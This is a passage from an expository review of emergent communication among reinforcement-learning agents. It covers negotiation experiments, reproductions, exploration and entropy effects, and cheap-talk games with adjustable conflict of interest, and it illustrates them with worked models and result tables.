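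The comparison with visible offers is more relevant to talk between self-interested negotiators. The incentive problem is less severe when offers are visible, because B can refuse an offer that ignores its wishes. Messages still added nothing to the average score. The offers may already have conveyed most of what the agents were willing to reveal, or the agents may have failed to develop a code. The score of 0.87 left room for improvement, so the offers had not revealed everything useful.

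The prosocial results are clearer evidence of a learning failure. Pairs with both channels scored 0.92, while pairs with messages only scored 0.99. The pairs with both channels could have ignored the visible offers and used the same messages as the other pairs. Because the two agents in a pair shared one reward, they had no conflict of interest and both would have gained, but they did not learn to do this in training.

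Even a clean comparison of joint scores can miss some effects of talk. According to Lowe and colleagues, a gain in reward when a channel is added is a useful but coarse indicator of communication. Michael Noukhovitch's *Emergent Communication* (2019), an introduction to the field, recommends the same comparison for cooperative games but cautions that it is less clear in competitive ones. If B persuaded A to give up a pepper that both valued at 8, the message would move 8 points from A to B and leave the joint score unchanged. To detect that, researchers would need to measure each agent's reward separately, and preferably also change a message and watch what the receiver does.

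The prosocial advantage may also be fragile. ASAPP Research's *Reproduce ICLR2018 submission "Emergent Communication through Negotiation"* (2017), a partial public reproduction, reported about 0.83 for prosocial pairs with messages only and at least 0.90 for those with no channel. The original paper found the opposite order. The reproduction had no test set and some of its runs were still improving, so its figures are weak evidence against the published ones.

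Training settings can greatly affect the score. A self-interested pair with both channels scored only about 0.25 under one set of entropy bonuses. The score rose to at least 0.80 after the developers cut the bonus on the choice to accept from 0.5 to 0.05 and halved the bonus on offers. The game and the rewards were the same in both runs.

### Partners with different rewards

The paired experiments did not test what happens when an agent is unsure whom it is talking to, so Cao and colleagues trained one agent with a community of partners that differed in how prosocial they were. The varied community was also a harder test of negotiation, because agents that train with a single partner tend to fit their behaviour to that partner. Negotiation went better when the agent could identify its partner by a name-tag.

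A small example shows how a name-tag could help a listener. Suppose each partner is equally likely to prefer the pepper or the cherry. Half the partners are prosocial and send "square" only if they prefer the pepper. The other half are self-interested and always send "square", because it wins them more. A listener that hears "square" without knowing the sender should believe with probability 2/3 that the sender prefers the pepper. Knowing that the sender is prosocial would make the listener certain, while knowing that the sender is self-interested would leave the probability at 1/2.

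Name-tags let the listener trust some partners and ignore others, whereas without them the self-interested partners make the symbol unreliable no matter who sends it. The researchers assigned the tags, so a self-interested partner could not pretend to be someone else, as it could with an ordinary message. The tags may also help by letting agents adjust their offers to each partner, which would work even if nobody's messages meant anything.

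### Does conflict of interest rule out talk?

Cao and colleagues concluded that cooperation is necessary for language to emerge. They related this result to a hypothesis from language evolution research that also treats cooperation as a prerequisite, and to Crawford and Sobel's theory. They took the theory to mean that agents should not be expected to communicate once their interests diverge "by a finite amount".

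But the theory rules out informative messages only once the bias reaches a threshold. The negotiation game also has no single bias to compare with that threshold, because the degree of conflict changes with each round's items and values. In the game where A's values were 8, 7 and 1, the agents competed directly for the peppers, but both could gain if A took more cherries and B took more peppers.

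The experiment contains evidence against the broader conclusion. Self-interested agents improved their offers over several turns when those offers were visible, so partial conflict did not stop them from exchanging useful information. They did not use the cheap-talk channel, but in the messages-only condition the hidden offer is enough to explain why.

The researchers also suggested that the lack of repeated play was partly responsible. They had noticed that an agent could lie because nothing linked its messages to its private offer. In a repeated game, its partner could punish it for secretly proposing a division that did not match its words. This suggestion fits the hidden-offer analysis better than it fits the claim that language needs cooperation, because punishment could make lying unprofitable without changing what the agents want.

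The result nevertheless became a standard example of how hard it is for self-interested agents to communicate. The announcement of the 2018 *Emergent Communication Workshop* at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, cited it as an example of this difficulty.

### A reproduction with a different winner

In *Emergent Communication under Competition*, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2021) tried to show that agents with partly conflicting interests can learn to communicate by ordinary reinforcement learning. They found supporting evidence in a simpler game with adjustable conflict, then returned to the negotiation game to examine why agents had not communicated there.

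They trained new self-interested agents under the same four conditions. The original code was not public, so they worked with the original researchers and spent several weeks looking for the cause of any differences. When offers were visible, they largely reproduced the earlier results, except that A did slightly better than B instead of the two sharing the gains evenly.

With no channel, one agent again took almost everything, but this time it was A instead of B, who had won in the original experiment. Noukhovitch and colleagues considered their own result reasonable because the first player also has the advantage in the ultimatum game. Varying the number of turns, as in the 2018 experiment, did not remove A's advantage.

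The results differed mainly in the messages-only condition. The 2018 agents received roughly equal average rewards, with large swings during training. The new agents behaved almost exactly as they did without a channel, and agent A took nearly everything.

The two results may be more similar than they look. If the 2018 agents alternated between taking the whole pool and getting nothing, their average rewards would be about equal even though hardly any games ended in a fair split. In both experiments, one agent usually took everything when offers were hidden. The experiments differed in whether it was always the same agent, and the hidden-offer argument does not predict which agent should win.

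### An agent that hides its offers

The 2021 researchers tested whether the agents failed to communicate because they could not develop a code. They replaced the arbitrary symbols with a mask. For each of the three item types, an agent chose whether to show or hide the corresponding part of its actual offer. An agent could reveal its whole offer by leaving all three parts unmasked, which is much easier to learn than a new language.

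The rewards did not change. B tended to reveal its offers, while A learned to mask everything. Noukhovitch and colleagues concluded that A had learned to suppress communication because it was already winning. If both agents could see the offers, A would have to settle for a smaller share.

From this they derived a condition for communication, which is that both agents must be able to do better with it than without it. The agents need not share a reward or have identical interests. An agent that dominates when nobody communicates, and would do worse if information were exchanged, can be expected to learn to stay silent.

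The result with the mask is good evidence that A did not stay silent because inventing symbols was difficult. It is weaker evidence about cheap talk, because an unmasked part of an offer is always true. With ordinary messages, A could also have described a generous offer and carried out a greedy one.

The masking result also depends on B accepting offers it cannot see. B would get little from accepting a completely hidden offer and might do better by holding out. The researchers observed that B learned too easily to accept whatever A proposed.

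The learning rule may be one reason. If B gets almost nothing whether it accepts or refuses, its rewards stay close to their recent average, and REINFORCE hardly changes its policy. B could then keep using a losing strategy even if a tougher one would eventually earn more. If so, B's behaviour was partly a failure of learning, and A's silence was a sensible response to it.

### Accepting an offer by repeating it

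Noukhovitch and colleagues then changed how a negotiation ends. In the original game, an agent accepted the last offer by choosing a separate action. In their modified version, that action had no effect, and the game ended only when an agent proposed the same division as the other agent had on the previous turn.

The researchers wanted to make B harder to exploit. B could no longer give A the whole pool just by learning to accept, and A didn't dominate as easily when neither agent could see the other's proposals. The agents still had private values, a free message channel and rewards based only on their own share.

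Without any channel, both agents now did badly, so both stood to gain from communicating. When they could exchange messages but not see offers, both earned clearly more than without a channel, though training was still somewhat unstable and the total reward was low. With visible offers, the results resembled those of the original game, although B now did slightly better than A. Self-interested agents had learned to use cheap talk without any change to their reward function.

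The researchers attribute this to the fairer starting point, but the new rule also changes whether A's description of its offer is credible. In the earlier pool, A could describe a division worth 37 to itself and 35 to B. If B believes the message, it accepts under the old rule and repeats that division under the new one.

| A's hidden offer | A's payoff under the original rule | A's payoff under the new rule |
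|---|---|---|
| The division A described | 37 | 37 |
| Everything for A | 76 | No deal on that turn |

Lying raises A's payoff from 37 to 76 under the original rule. Under the new rule, if A lies, B proposes the division it heard, which doesn't match A's secret claim, so the game continues. A gains from being believed only if its description is accurate, which makes the message self-signalling in Farrell and Rabin's terms.

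Messages also became much more useful for reaching any deal. The pool can be divided in 6 × 6 × 2 = 72 ways, since A can take zero to five peppers, zero to five cherries, and zero or one strawberry. If B chose a division at random, it would match A's hidden offer once in 72 attempts on average. A message that identifies the division lets B match the offer without guessing, which benefits both agents even if they disagree about which division is best.

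The modification therefore both removed one agent's advantage in the silent game and made honest descriptions of an offer worth sending. Another experiment could separate these effects by giving both agents an equal chance of winning without communication while keeping the original acceptance rule. If the hidden-offer argument is right, their descriptions would still be worthless, even though both agents could gain if both were honest.

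The modified game shows that agents can learn to use a message channel without a prosocial reward. It gives less evidence about whether they reveal their private values. Noukhovitch and colleagues infer communication from the higher rewards of both agents, but the agents could earn those rewards by using symbols to name a division and repeat it. This would help them close a deal even if neither agent learned what the other wanted.

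## How learners can fall silent even when talking would pay

Two agents with the same reward have nothing to gain from misleading each other, but they may never develop a shared code for communicating. Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, trace this to a joint exploration problem. The sender learns to use its symbols only if they change what the receiver does, and the receiver learns to respond only if the symbols carry information. At the start of training, the symbols are random and the receiver has no useful response to them, so neither agent's rewards push it towards a code.

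### A model with two states and two messages

The following model is an original illustration, not a published result. B prefers either the pepper or the cherry, with equal probability, and sends "square" for the pepper or "circle" for the cherry. A then offers one of the two items. B sends the symbol that matches its preference with probability 1/2 + x, and A offers the item that the symbol stands for with probability 1/2 + y. A offers the right item if both agents follow the code or if both depart from it, which happens with probability

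(1/2 + x)(1/2 + y) + (1/2 − x)(1/2 − y) = 1/2 + 2xy

Babbling is the point x = y = 0, where A is right half the time. The code works perfectly at x = y = 1/2, and so does the code with the symbols swapped, at x = y = −1/2.

A earns 1 point for offering the right item, and B earns s points when A does so. If s is 1, the agents share a reward. If s is negative, B does better when A guesses wrong. When each agent takes small gradient steps to raise its own expected payoff,

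x changes at the rate 2sy

y changes at the rate 2x

B's rate depends only on whether A listens, and A's only on whether B's symbols are informative. At babbling both rates are zero.

If s is positive, babbling is unstable. When B's symbols happen to be slightly regular, A starts to follow them a little, which gives B a reason to use them more consistently, and both tendencies grow together at the rate 2√s. If s is negative, B responds to A's following the symbols by reversing them to mislead A. A then learns the reversed code, and B reverses it again. The quantity x² − sy² stays constant, so play circles around babbling without reaching it.

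Real agents have to estimate these rates from noisy rewards. If x is 0.01, A is right 51 per cent of the time when it always follows the symbols and 49 per cent when it always does the opposite. A would need about 10,000 games to learn with reasonable confidence which strategy works better.

Now give each agent an entropy bonus with weight L. Near babbling, the entropy of B's policy falls by about 2x² as x moves away from zero, so the bonus pulls x back at the rate 4Lx. It does the same to y:

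x changes at the rate 2sy − 4Lx

y changes at the rate 2x − 4Ly

When s is positive, a small deviation from babbling grows only if L is less than √s/2. Above that threshold, babbling is stable, even though both agents would earn more points with a code. When s is negative, even a small bonus turns the circles into a spiral that ends in babbling.

| B's gain when A is right (s) | No bonus | L = 0.05 | L = 0.2 |
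|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a code develops | a code develops | a code develops |
| 0.04 | a code develops | a weak code develops | babbling |
| −0.04 | play circles | babbling | babbling |
| −1 | play circles | babbling | babbling |

The code at s = 0.04 and L = 0.05 is weak because the bonus still rewards B for randomness, so B chooses the right symbol only about 69 per cent of the time.

With the larger bonus, B's symbols end up random and A ignores them at both 0.04 and −0.04, although honest talk would be worthwhile in only one of these cases. Giving B a prosocial reward does not reveal which case it was, because raising s to 1 starts communication from either value. The 2018 experiment's comparison of self-interested and prosocial agents has this weakness. Removing the bonus is more informative, because a code then develops at 0.04, while play cycles at −0.04.

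Entropy bonuses on messages remain in use. In *From Grunts to Lexicons* (2025), a study of cooperative foraging, agents train independently with an entropy bonus on both their actions and their messages.

Exploration can also damage a code after the agents have found one. Calvano and colleagues found that a sender learns to stop babbling when its interests match the receiver's, but that its exploration makes the receiver cautious. Suppose the state is a number between 0 and 1, and the sender reports it truthfully 80 per cent of the time and picks a random report otherwise. A report of 0.90 then implies an average state of 0.82, so the receiver chooses 0.82. When the state is 0.90, the sender does better to report 1, because the receiver then chooses 0.90. The sender exaggerates even though both want the same outcome, and states near the extremes end up sharing a message.

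### When ignoring messages is a good habit

In the two-state model A has no favourite item, so it benefits from following even a faint regularity in B's symbols. In many other tasks, the receiver has a single best action without communication. Eccles and colleagues point out that such a receiver should ignore messages that are close enough to random.

In the earlier example with two prosocial agents, A values the pepper at 8 and the cherry at 2, while B values them at either 2 and 8 or 9 and 1. Without information, A does best to keep the pepper. Suppose A hears "square", and let p be the probability that B prefers the pepper. Keeping the pepper gives an average total of 16 − 7p, and giving it to B gives 4 + 7p, so A gains by giving it up only if p is above 6/7.

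B could therefore send the right symbol five times out of six, and A would still do best to ignore it. While A ignores it, B gains nothing by becoming more consistent. Babbling can persist here even without an entropy bonus or a conflict of interest, although both agents would gain from a reliable code.

### Cooperative agents that needed a push

Eccles and colleagues tested whether agents could stop babbling if training gave one of them a reason to start communicating. They trained independent agents with a shared reward and added two terms to the training objective, one to encourage signalling and one to encourage listening.

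The signalling term encourages the sender to use many different symbols overall but to favour particular ones in each situation. An ordinary entropy bonus also rewards randomness within each situation, so a sender can maximise it by babbling. Pushing the sender all the way to a fixed symbol for each situation led to poor solutions, so the researchers usually set a target of about half the maximum entropy within each situation. *Inductive Bias for Emergent Communication in a Continuous Setting* (2023), which uses the same method, gives a likely explanation. A sender that gradually changes its favourite symbol must pass through a point where the old and new ones are equally likely, and a strict penalty on randomness keeps it from reaching that point.

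The listening term rewards the receiver for how much its action probabilities differ from an estimate of what they would be without messages. Neither term rewards a correct or useful message. Most ways of responding to messages hurt performance, but a receiver that responds at all gives the sender something to learn from.

In the first task, each agent saw an image of a handwritten digit. The sender chose one of 20 symbols, and the receiver had to name the sum of the two digits. Both earned 1 point for a correct answer. Without communication, the receiver could at best guess the sender's digit and be right one time in ten.

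The second task, Treasure Hunt, was a grid with four vertical tunnels and treasure at the bottom of one of them. One agent could find the treasure efficiently but not reach it, while the other could reach it but had to search the tunnels. They could exchange five symbols, and both earned a point each time the second agent collected the treasure.

| Added terms | Digit task: successful runs | Treasure Hunt: successful runs | Treasure Hunt: average reward |
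|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% | 12.45 |
| Signalling | 98% | 84% | 14.22 |
| Listening | 88% | 64% | 13.94 |
| Both | 100% | 94% | 15.14 |

Each condition had 50 runs. A run of the digit task counted as successful if its final reward was above 0.2, and a run of Treasure Hunt if it was above 13, the most that any of 50 pairs earned without a channel. In the digit task, runs with no added terms finished at 0.1, the score for guessing. Rewarding the sender for influencing the receiver did not help significantly in either task.

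The researchers also tracked how much each agent could gain from the channel, given its partner's current behaviour. The receiver's possible gain rose before the sender's with the signalling term, and after it with the listening term. The joint exploration account predicts this pattern, which supports the account more strongly than the final scores alone.

Eccles and colleagues tested whether the messages in Treasure Hunt mattered by overriding them with the symbol that most strongly indicated one tunnel. In a typical successful run, the collecting agent then reached that tunnel in about 36 steps instead of 101. But many pairs had learned only a limited code. In this run, the finder watched only the rightmost tunnel and reported whether the treasure was there, leaving its partner to search the others.

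The added signalling and listening terms did not change the game's payoffs, yet the agents earned more with them, so their earlier silence was a failure of learning. Results from the same method would be harder to interpret in a negotiation, because the signalling term would push a sender to reveal information even if this lowered its own payoff. Eccles and colleagues studied only fully cooperative tasks and warned that when interests are mixed, signalling and listening can leave an agent open to exploitation. A fairer test would remove both terms once communication had begun and see whether it lasted.

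### Measuring whether a message has any effect

Lowe and colleagues studied matrix games in which some agents sent informative messages that their partners ignored. Eccles and colleagues turned measures from that work into training terms. The simplest of those measures, speaker consistency, is how well an agent's message predicts the agent's next action, so it can detect signalling but not listening.

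Lowe and colleagues showed that an obvious way to detect listening, looking for a link between one agent's message and the other's action across many games, can miss perfect communication. Suppose the sender always truthfully announces its next action and the receiver always chooses the best reply. Because the payoffs change randomly from game to game, the best reply to a given announcement is the first action in half the games and the second in the other half. The announcement and the reply therefore look unrelated when averaged over the games.

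Their alternative, the causal influence of communication, examines each game separately and changes only the message. For one game the measure is

Σ p(a, m) · log [p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m))]

summed over all actions a and messages m. Here p(m) is the probability that the sender chooses m, and p(a, m) is p(m) times the probability that the receiver takes action a after m. The researchers then average over games.

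By this formula, messages that have no effect score zero. The published scores have a higher minimum, the logarithm of the number of available symbols. In games with two actions and four symbols, the minimum was 1.386 and the agents averaged 1.408. With eight actions and ten symbols, the minimum and the average were both 2.303.

Lowe and colleagues had first tried several games with the same payoffs in every round, and the agents did not learn to communicate in any of them. When the agents' interests partly coincided, each settled on a single action, and when their interests were directly opposed, they cycled between actions. The researchers suggest that an agent found it easier to adapt to its partner's usual behaviour than to learn a code. They then randomised the payoffs to make partners less predictable, which produced the informative but useless messages.

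Besides scrambling the messages and separating the networks, the researchers left the part of the network that produces messages untrained. Speaker consistency was still 0.171 in the two-action games, compared with 0.202 after normal training. With eight actions it was 0.686, higher than the 0.541 after normal training. The shared layers' outputs already differed according to the action the agent was about to take, so even random connections from those layers to the symbols reflected that action.

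Giving the agents a memory of the previous five rounds and a more advanced learning algorithm did not change the pattern. In two-action games, consistency was 0.169 with real messages and 0.195 with scrambled ones.

These experiments show that the receivers ignored the messages, but not why. An accurate announcement would have helped the sender in some of the random games and hurt it in others, so weak incentives and failed learning are both possible explanations.

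### How agents weigh experience

Learners with the same incentives can also reach different outcomes because they weigh past rewards differently. *Cheap talk, reinforcement learning, and the emergence of cooperation* (Alexander, 2015) modelled people in a social network who learn from rewards and exchange free messages. The messages could move an initially uncooperative population to mutually beneficial cooperation if people gave older rewards less weight than recent ones.

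Discounting old rewards could help agents respond more quickly when a partner starts to cooperate or to use a signal reliably. Under some learning rules, an agent adds up everything each action has earned and chooses each action with probability proportional to its total. After 1,000 rounds at 1 point each, a 3-point reward adds only 0.3 per cent to an action's total. If old rewards lose 1 per cent of their weight each round, the total levels off at 100, and the same reward adds 3 per cent.

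In *The Signaler-Responder Game*, Bhuckory and Krishnamachari (2024) studied a sender that sometimes needs help and a receiver that can respond to its signal. It is always an equilibrium for the sender never to signal and the receiver never to respond. Their agents use Thompson sampling, in which each agent keeps a running estimate of how its partner behaves, draws at random from that estimate, and chooses the strategy that looks best under the draw. In one setting, where the sender needed help 80 per cent of the time and each signal reduced its payoff by 0.5, the agents learned to signal and respond. Bhuckory and Krishnamachari conclude that their learners reach efficient equilibria when several exist.

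One of their cases does not fit this conclusion. Signals were free, and the sender needed help only 10 per cent of the time. The receiver lost 0.8 points whenever it responded, and both agents gained 1 point if the response was useful. The sender signalled constantly half the time and only when it needed help the other half. About 18 per cent of its signals were genuine, far below the 80 per cent that would make responding worthwhile, so the receiver learned to ignore them.

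Both agents would have done better if the sender had signalled only when it needed help and the receiver had responded. The sender would have averaged 0.10 instead of −0.05, and the receiver 0.02 instead of 0. But a false alarm did not lower the sender's immediate reward, and its learning rule did not account for how false alarms would change the receiver's behaviour. Communication failed because the sender had only a weak reason to keep its signal reliable, even though the agents' interests did not conflict over responding to a real need.

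### Finding the channel and finding the code

The 2019 experiments gave agents a channel that was always open, but in *Cheap Talk Discovery and Utilization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lo, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2023), the agents have to find it first. A receiver must choose between two exits, and only the sender, in another room, knows which is correct. They can communicate only from a working phone booth. The correct exit earns 1 point and the wrong one loses 0.5, so guessing earns 0.25 on average.

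The agents ended up guessing under every standard method the researchers tried. Some methods used information about the whole maze during training, which should have made it easier to credit the right actions, but the senders still did not reach the booth. Visiting it brought no reward until both agents were there and had a code.

Lo and colleagues trained the agents in two stages. The first stage rewarded them for being where a sender's actions could change what the receiver observed, while preventing them from settling on a meaning for any symbol. Once the agents had learned where to go, the second stage passed the receiver's errors back into the sender's network, so that the sender could adjust its messages to reduce them. The agents then did much better than guessing, but they fell back to guessing when either stage was removed.

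This second step is hard to apply to self-interested negotiators because it trains the sender to reduce the receiver's errors, whether or not the sender benefits. If the sender then became informative, the reason might be that its incentives had changed, not only its ability to learn.

Encouraging agents to send useful messages can fail even in cooperative tasks. *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (2025) describes an extra reward for messages that changed how well the recipient expected to do. A large reward disrupted learning of the main task, and a small one had no effect.

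In *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, Chauhan and Bera (2026) tried to identify which part of learning fails. In one of their simulations, two robot arms handle a shared object, and only one agent knows the target. There are four possible targets and four symbols, enough to name each one. They ran each condition 25 times.

| Sender and receiver | Average success |
|---|---|
| No messages | 49% |
| Both learned from scratch | 56% |
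| Learned sender, starting with a trained receiver | 86% |
| Scripted sender, learned receiver | 94% |

The runs with a scripted sender show that four symbols were enough and that a receiver could learn to use them. Agents that had to develop their own code did not clearly do better than silent agents. When a new run started with a receiver that had already learned to respond to symbols in a scripted run, most senders learned to use the channel.

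Chauhan and Bera conclude that the agents' difficulty was in discovering a code, since they could represent one and keep using it. The size of the improvement is weaker evidence, because the new runs started with both agents' movement skills as well as the receiver's listening skills, and added 15 million training steps to the 15 million in the scripted run. The researchers did not test whether agents starting from scratch would find a code with more time.

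Learning from scratch worked much better in another of their tasks, where a ground vehicle had to reach a destination that only an aerial observer could see. Pairs succeeded 98 per cent of the time with learned messages and never without messages. The tasks differ in other ways, but the result fits the idea that agents find a code more easily when they have no other way to succeed.

Even agents that eventually succeeded could look silent for a long time. Chauhan and Bera report that their learned channel used a single symbol for roughly the first 2 million steps. They also describe a channel that seemed to have failed, with a success rate of 0.38, but reached 0.98 by 13 million steps.

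## Simulations in which the conflict of interest can be adjusted

Agents with identical interests can also fail to develop a code, so a failure to communicate between self-interested agents does not prove that their conflicting interests caused it. The 2018 experiment compared only two rewards, an agent's own payoff and the joint total. Three later studies vary the degree of conflict in steps and measure how much the agents communicate. All three find that agents with a moderate conflict of interest learn to exchange information, but their results differ on whether the agents ever settle on a code.

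### Targets on a circle

*Emergent Communication under Competition*, the 2021 study that re-ran the negotiation game, begins with a simpler game. The sender sees its target, a random angle on a circle, and sends one symbol. The receiver, which cannot see either target, reads the symbol and names an angle. Its own target is b degrees further round the circle than the sender's. Each agent's loss is the distance between the named angle and its own target.

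When the bias is zero, the agents have the same target angle. When it is 180 degrees, their targets are opposite, so moving a degree closer to one target means moving a degree away from the other. For biases in between, the agents' losses add up to the bias at any angle on the shorter arc between their targets. If the symbols carry no information, every angle is on average 90 degrees from each target.

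| Bias | Each agent's loss without information | Each agent's loss if the receiver lands halfway | Sender's loss if the receiver hits its own target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| 30° | 90 | 15 | 30 |
| 60° | 90 | 30 | 60 |
| 90° | 90 | 45 | 90 |
| 120° | 90 | 60 | 120 |
| 150° | 90 | 75 | 150 |
| 180° | 90 | 90 | 180 |

Both agents could therefore gain from communicating at any bias below 180 degrees, though the gain shrinks as the bias grows.

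Noukhovitch and colleagues trained neural networks at these seven biases. The sender learned by REINFORCE with an entropy bonus. The receiver had an easier task because its loss depends smoothly on the angle it names, so training could use the exact gradient. For each bias, the researchers tried 100 combinations of training settings and reported the one with the lowest total loss, averaged over five random seeds.

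The total loss rose roughly in proportion to the bias. At a bias of 120 degrees, the messages carried erratic and negligible information, and at 180 degrees they were uninformative after some early instability. These results come from the best of 100 settings, so they show what self-interested agents can learn, which may be more than they usually learn.

The researchers read this as confirmation of Crawford and Sobel's theory, in which information falls with bias and then disappears, but the match is loose. In Crawford and Sobel's model, each interval has to be 4b longer than the one below it, where b is the bias. On the circle, the same calculation requires each arc to be 4b shorter than the one before (120 degrees shorter at a bias of 30 degrees). After a full turn, the first arc would have to be shorter than itself, which is impossible. So at any bias above zero, the circle has no informative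 equilibrium in which the receiver answers each symbol with one fixed angle, as the receivers in this experiment did.

The 2021 paper does not make this argument or analyze the game's equilibria. But the argument fits the paper's remark that the agents generally never converged to one policy, although they kept their losses low, so they were communicating without being in equilibrium.

### Information that costs the sender

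A low total loss does not show who benefits. At a bias of 120 degrees, the total is 120 whether each agent loses 60 or the sender loses 120 and the receiver loses nothing. Noukhovitch and colleagues call an exchange "communication" only if it benefits both agents, and "manipulation" if one agent gains from the information at the other's expense.

They found manipulation when they replaced the symbols with numbers. The sender drew each message from a bell curve and learned the curve's centre and width. These agents had a lower total loss than the ones with symbols. But at biases of 120 and 150 degrees, the receiver nearly always hit its own target, so the sender's loss was close to the full bias, compared with only 90 degrees if it had babbled.

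Below 90 degrees, even a fully exploited sender does better than a babbling one, as the table shows. Above 90 degrees, the sender should learn to stop informing the receiver, but these senders kept informing it, probably because they learned poorly. When the researchers had the sender learn the logarithm of the curve's variance instead of the variance itself, most of the manipulation disappeared, and at 120 degrees the two agents shared the loss fairly evenly.

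This second set of runs also casts doubt on 120 degrees as the limit of communication. At that bias, agents that sent symbols communicated almost nothing, while agents that sent numbers and had the better training communicated in a way that benefited both. The rewards were the same, so the limit found with symbols is partly due to the channel and the training.

To choose between training settings, the researchers suggest adding the two agents' squared losses, which favours an even split. At 120 degrees, an even split scores 7,200, full exploitation 14,400 and babbling 16,200. Lower scores are better, so the even split correctly ranks first, but exploitation ranks above babbling even though the sender would be better off babbling. The researchers call the measure a heuristic and advise checking that each agent does better than it would without communication. Measures of how much a message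 changes the receiver's behaviour have the same weakness, because an exploited sender's messages also change it a lot.

### Simple learners in Crawford and Sobel's own game

*Cheap Talking Algorithms* (Condorelli and Furlan, 2024) uses a version of Crawford and Sobel's game. Unlike the circle, this version has a known set of informative equilibria to compare the agents with. The state is 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, with equal probability. The sender has six messages and the receiver has eleven actions, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

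Condorelli and Furlan's agents are much simpler than neural networks. The sender keeps a table of estimated payoffs for each message in each state, and the receiver keeps one for each action after each message. After every game, each agent moves the relevant estimate a tenth of the way towards the payoff it just received. Both agents usually choose the option with the highest estimate and sometimes try others, but this exploration fades to zero. The agents have no memory of individual games, so neither can punish the other for a lie. Condorelli and Furlan interpret the results as describing strangers who meet at random in a large population.

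With only six states, the equilibria differ a little from those in the continuous game. A sender that sees 0.4 prefers the action 0.4 to 0.6 as long as its bias is below 0.1, so the full truth is an equilibrium up to that point. Some information is possible up to a bias of 0.3, compared with 1/4 in the continuous game. The last informative equilibrium separates the state 0 from the other five, whose average is 0.6, and a sender at 0 prefers the action 0 to 0.6 until its bias exceeds 0.3. Applying this test to every way of grouping the states gives the following:

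| Bias | States grouped in the most informative equilibrium | Receiver's actions | Receiver's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.10 | each state separate | equal to the state | 0 |
| 0.10 to 0.15 | 0; 0.2 and 0.4; 0.6 to 1 | 0, 0.3, 0.8 | 0.017 |
| 0.15 to 0.20 | 0 and 0.2; 0.4 to 1 | 0.1, 0.7 | 0.037 |
| 0.20 to 0.30 | 0; 0.2 to 1 | 0, 0.6 | 0.067 |
| above 0.30 | all together (babbling) | 0.5 | 0.117 |

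Condorelli and Furlan tested 101 biases between 0 and 0.5 and ran 1,000 simulations at each. Every run converged, typically in under a million games, and most ended almost exactly at an equilibrium. The exceptions were close to the biases where telling the full truth stops being an equilibrium and where babbling becomes the only equilibrium. Even there, an agent could have gained only about 0.00085 on average by changing its behaviour.

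Between biases of 0.1 and 0.3, the agents reached either the most informative equilibrium or the second most informative. They shifted to the less informative one as the bias approached the point where the sender would be nearly indifferent between the two. Babbling was also an equilibrium throughout this range, so a pair that started with random messages could have kept sending them.

When the bias was below 0.1, the agents did less well than their incentives allowed. They told the full truth only when the bias was almost zero, and by about 0.05 they had fallen to the three-group equilibrium in the table's second row. They came closer to the best equilibrium when exploration faded more slowly, so part of the shortfall was a failure of learning.

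The main results held with more states, with fewer or more messages, and with other formulas for the losses. But when low states were more likely than high ones, the receiver earned less than it would have from babbling and the sender earned more. This is manipulation as the 2021 study defines it, though here the sender exploited the receiver. Condorelli and Furlan say they have no convincing explanation for it.

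### A receiver that knows the code

Calvano and colleagues pair a similar learning sender with a much more capable receiver. The receiver is always given the sender's current probability of sending each message in each state, and it chooses the average state that the message implies. They have in mind a platform whose algorithm learns to advise people, such as hosts deciding what rent to charge, while those people work out what the advice means.

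If the two sides have the same interests, babbling cannot last. Suppose every message leads to the action 0.5, but the sender sends "square" slightly more often when it sees 0.9. The receiver then chooses slightly more than 0.5 after "square". This raises the sender's reward at 0.9 and lowers it at 0.1, so the sender learns to send "square" more often at 0.9 and less often at 0.1. The action after "square" then rises further, which reinforces both tendencies. Even a faint regularity affects the sender's rewards because the receiver responds to it at once, whereas in the two-state model the receiver had to discover it from its own rewards.

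The same reasoning rules out many partly informative outcomes. Calvano and colleagues prove that the sender can settle only on codes with three properties:

- States that share a message are next to each other.
- The middle state shares its message with no other state.
- Neighbouring groups of states differ in size by at most one.

The middle state is separate from the others because the receiver learns nothing from a message that the sender sends only by accident. The receiver therefore responds to such a message with 0.5, which is exactly what a sender at 0.5 wants.

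These properties limit how bad the final code can be. With 21 states, the worst code that satisfies them has groups of 4, 3, 2, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4 states. The receiver's average squared error is then about 0.0018, compared with 0.0917 under babbling, so the agents get 98 per cent of the gain over babbling that the full truth would have given them. With more states, the guaranteed share gets closer to 100 per cent. This share is high because it measures payoffs, and mistaking a state for its neighbour lowers them only slightly. On the scale of information used earlier, where 0 is babbling and 1 is the full truth, the same code scores only 0.68.

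The agents obtained between 98.0 and 99.5 per cent of the possible gain in 1,000 simulations that started from babbling, and between 98.5 and 99.7 per cent in another 1,000 that started from the full truth. None of these runs ended with the full truth, although it was the best outcome for both sides.

The reason is that exploration leads the sender to exaggerate, so states near 0 and 1 end up sharing messages. This happens mostly early in training, when exploration is heavy, but the resulting code is an equilibrium, so the agents can keep using it after exploration becomes rare. When the researchers reduced exploration very slowly to a very low level, the sender nearly always abandoned this code and learned to be fully truthful.

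### Why a biased sender keeps changing its messages

Calvano and colleagues prove that no equilibrium is stable once the sender's bias exceeds half the distance between neighbouring states. The instability again comes from the message that nobody uses on purpose.

In the earlier three-interval example with a bias of 0.05, the best choice for a sender that saw 0.45 was 0.50, but the receiver chose 0.30. Suppose the sender also has a spare message that it sends only when exploring. The receiver hears this message equally often in every state, so it learns nothing about the state and chooses 0.50. A sender that sees 0.45 then learns that the spare message leads to 0.50 and starts using it, and the three-interval code breaks down.

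This problem doesn't arise in an equilibrium without exploration, because the receiver can treat an unexpected message as one of the usual ones. The sender could also use up the spare messages by spreading each interval over several of them, but this is unstable too. If the sender uses two messages interchangeably, a chance difference between them grows until they mean different things.

The theorem also applies to babbling, even at biases so large that babbling is the only equilibrium. Suppose the bias is 0.4 and one message leads to an action of 0.51 while the rest lead to 0.50. A sender at state 1 wants 1.4, so the higher action reduces its loss by about 0.018. A sender at state 0 wants 0.4, so the higher action increases its loss by 0.002. Senders therefore learn to use the message at state 1 and avoid it at state 0, and it comes to mean a high state.

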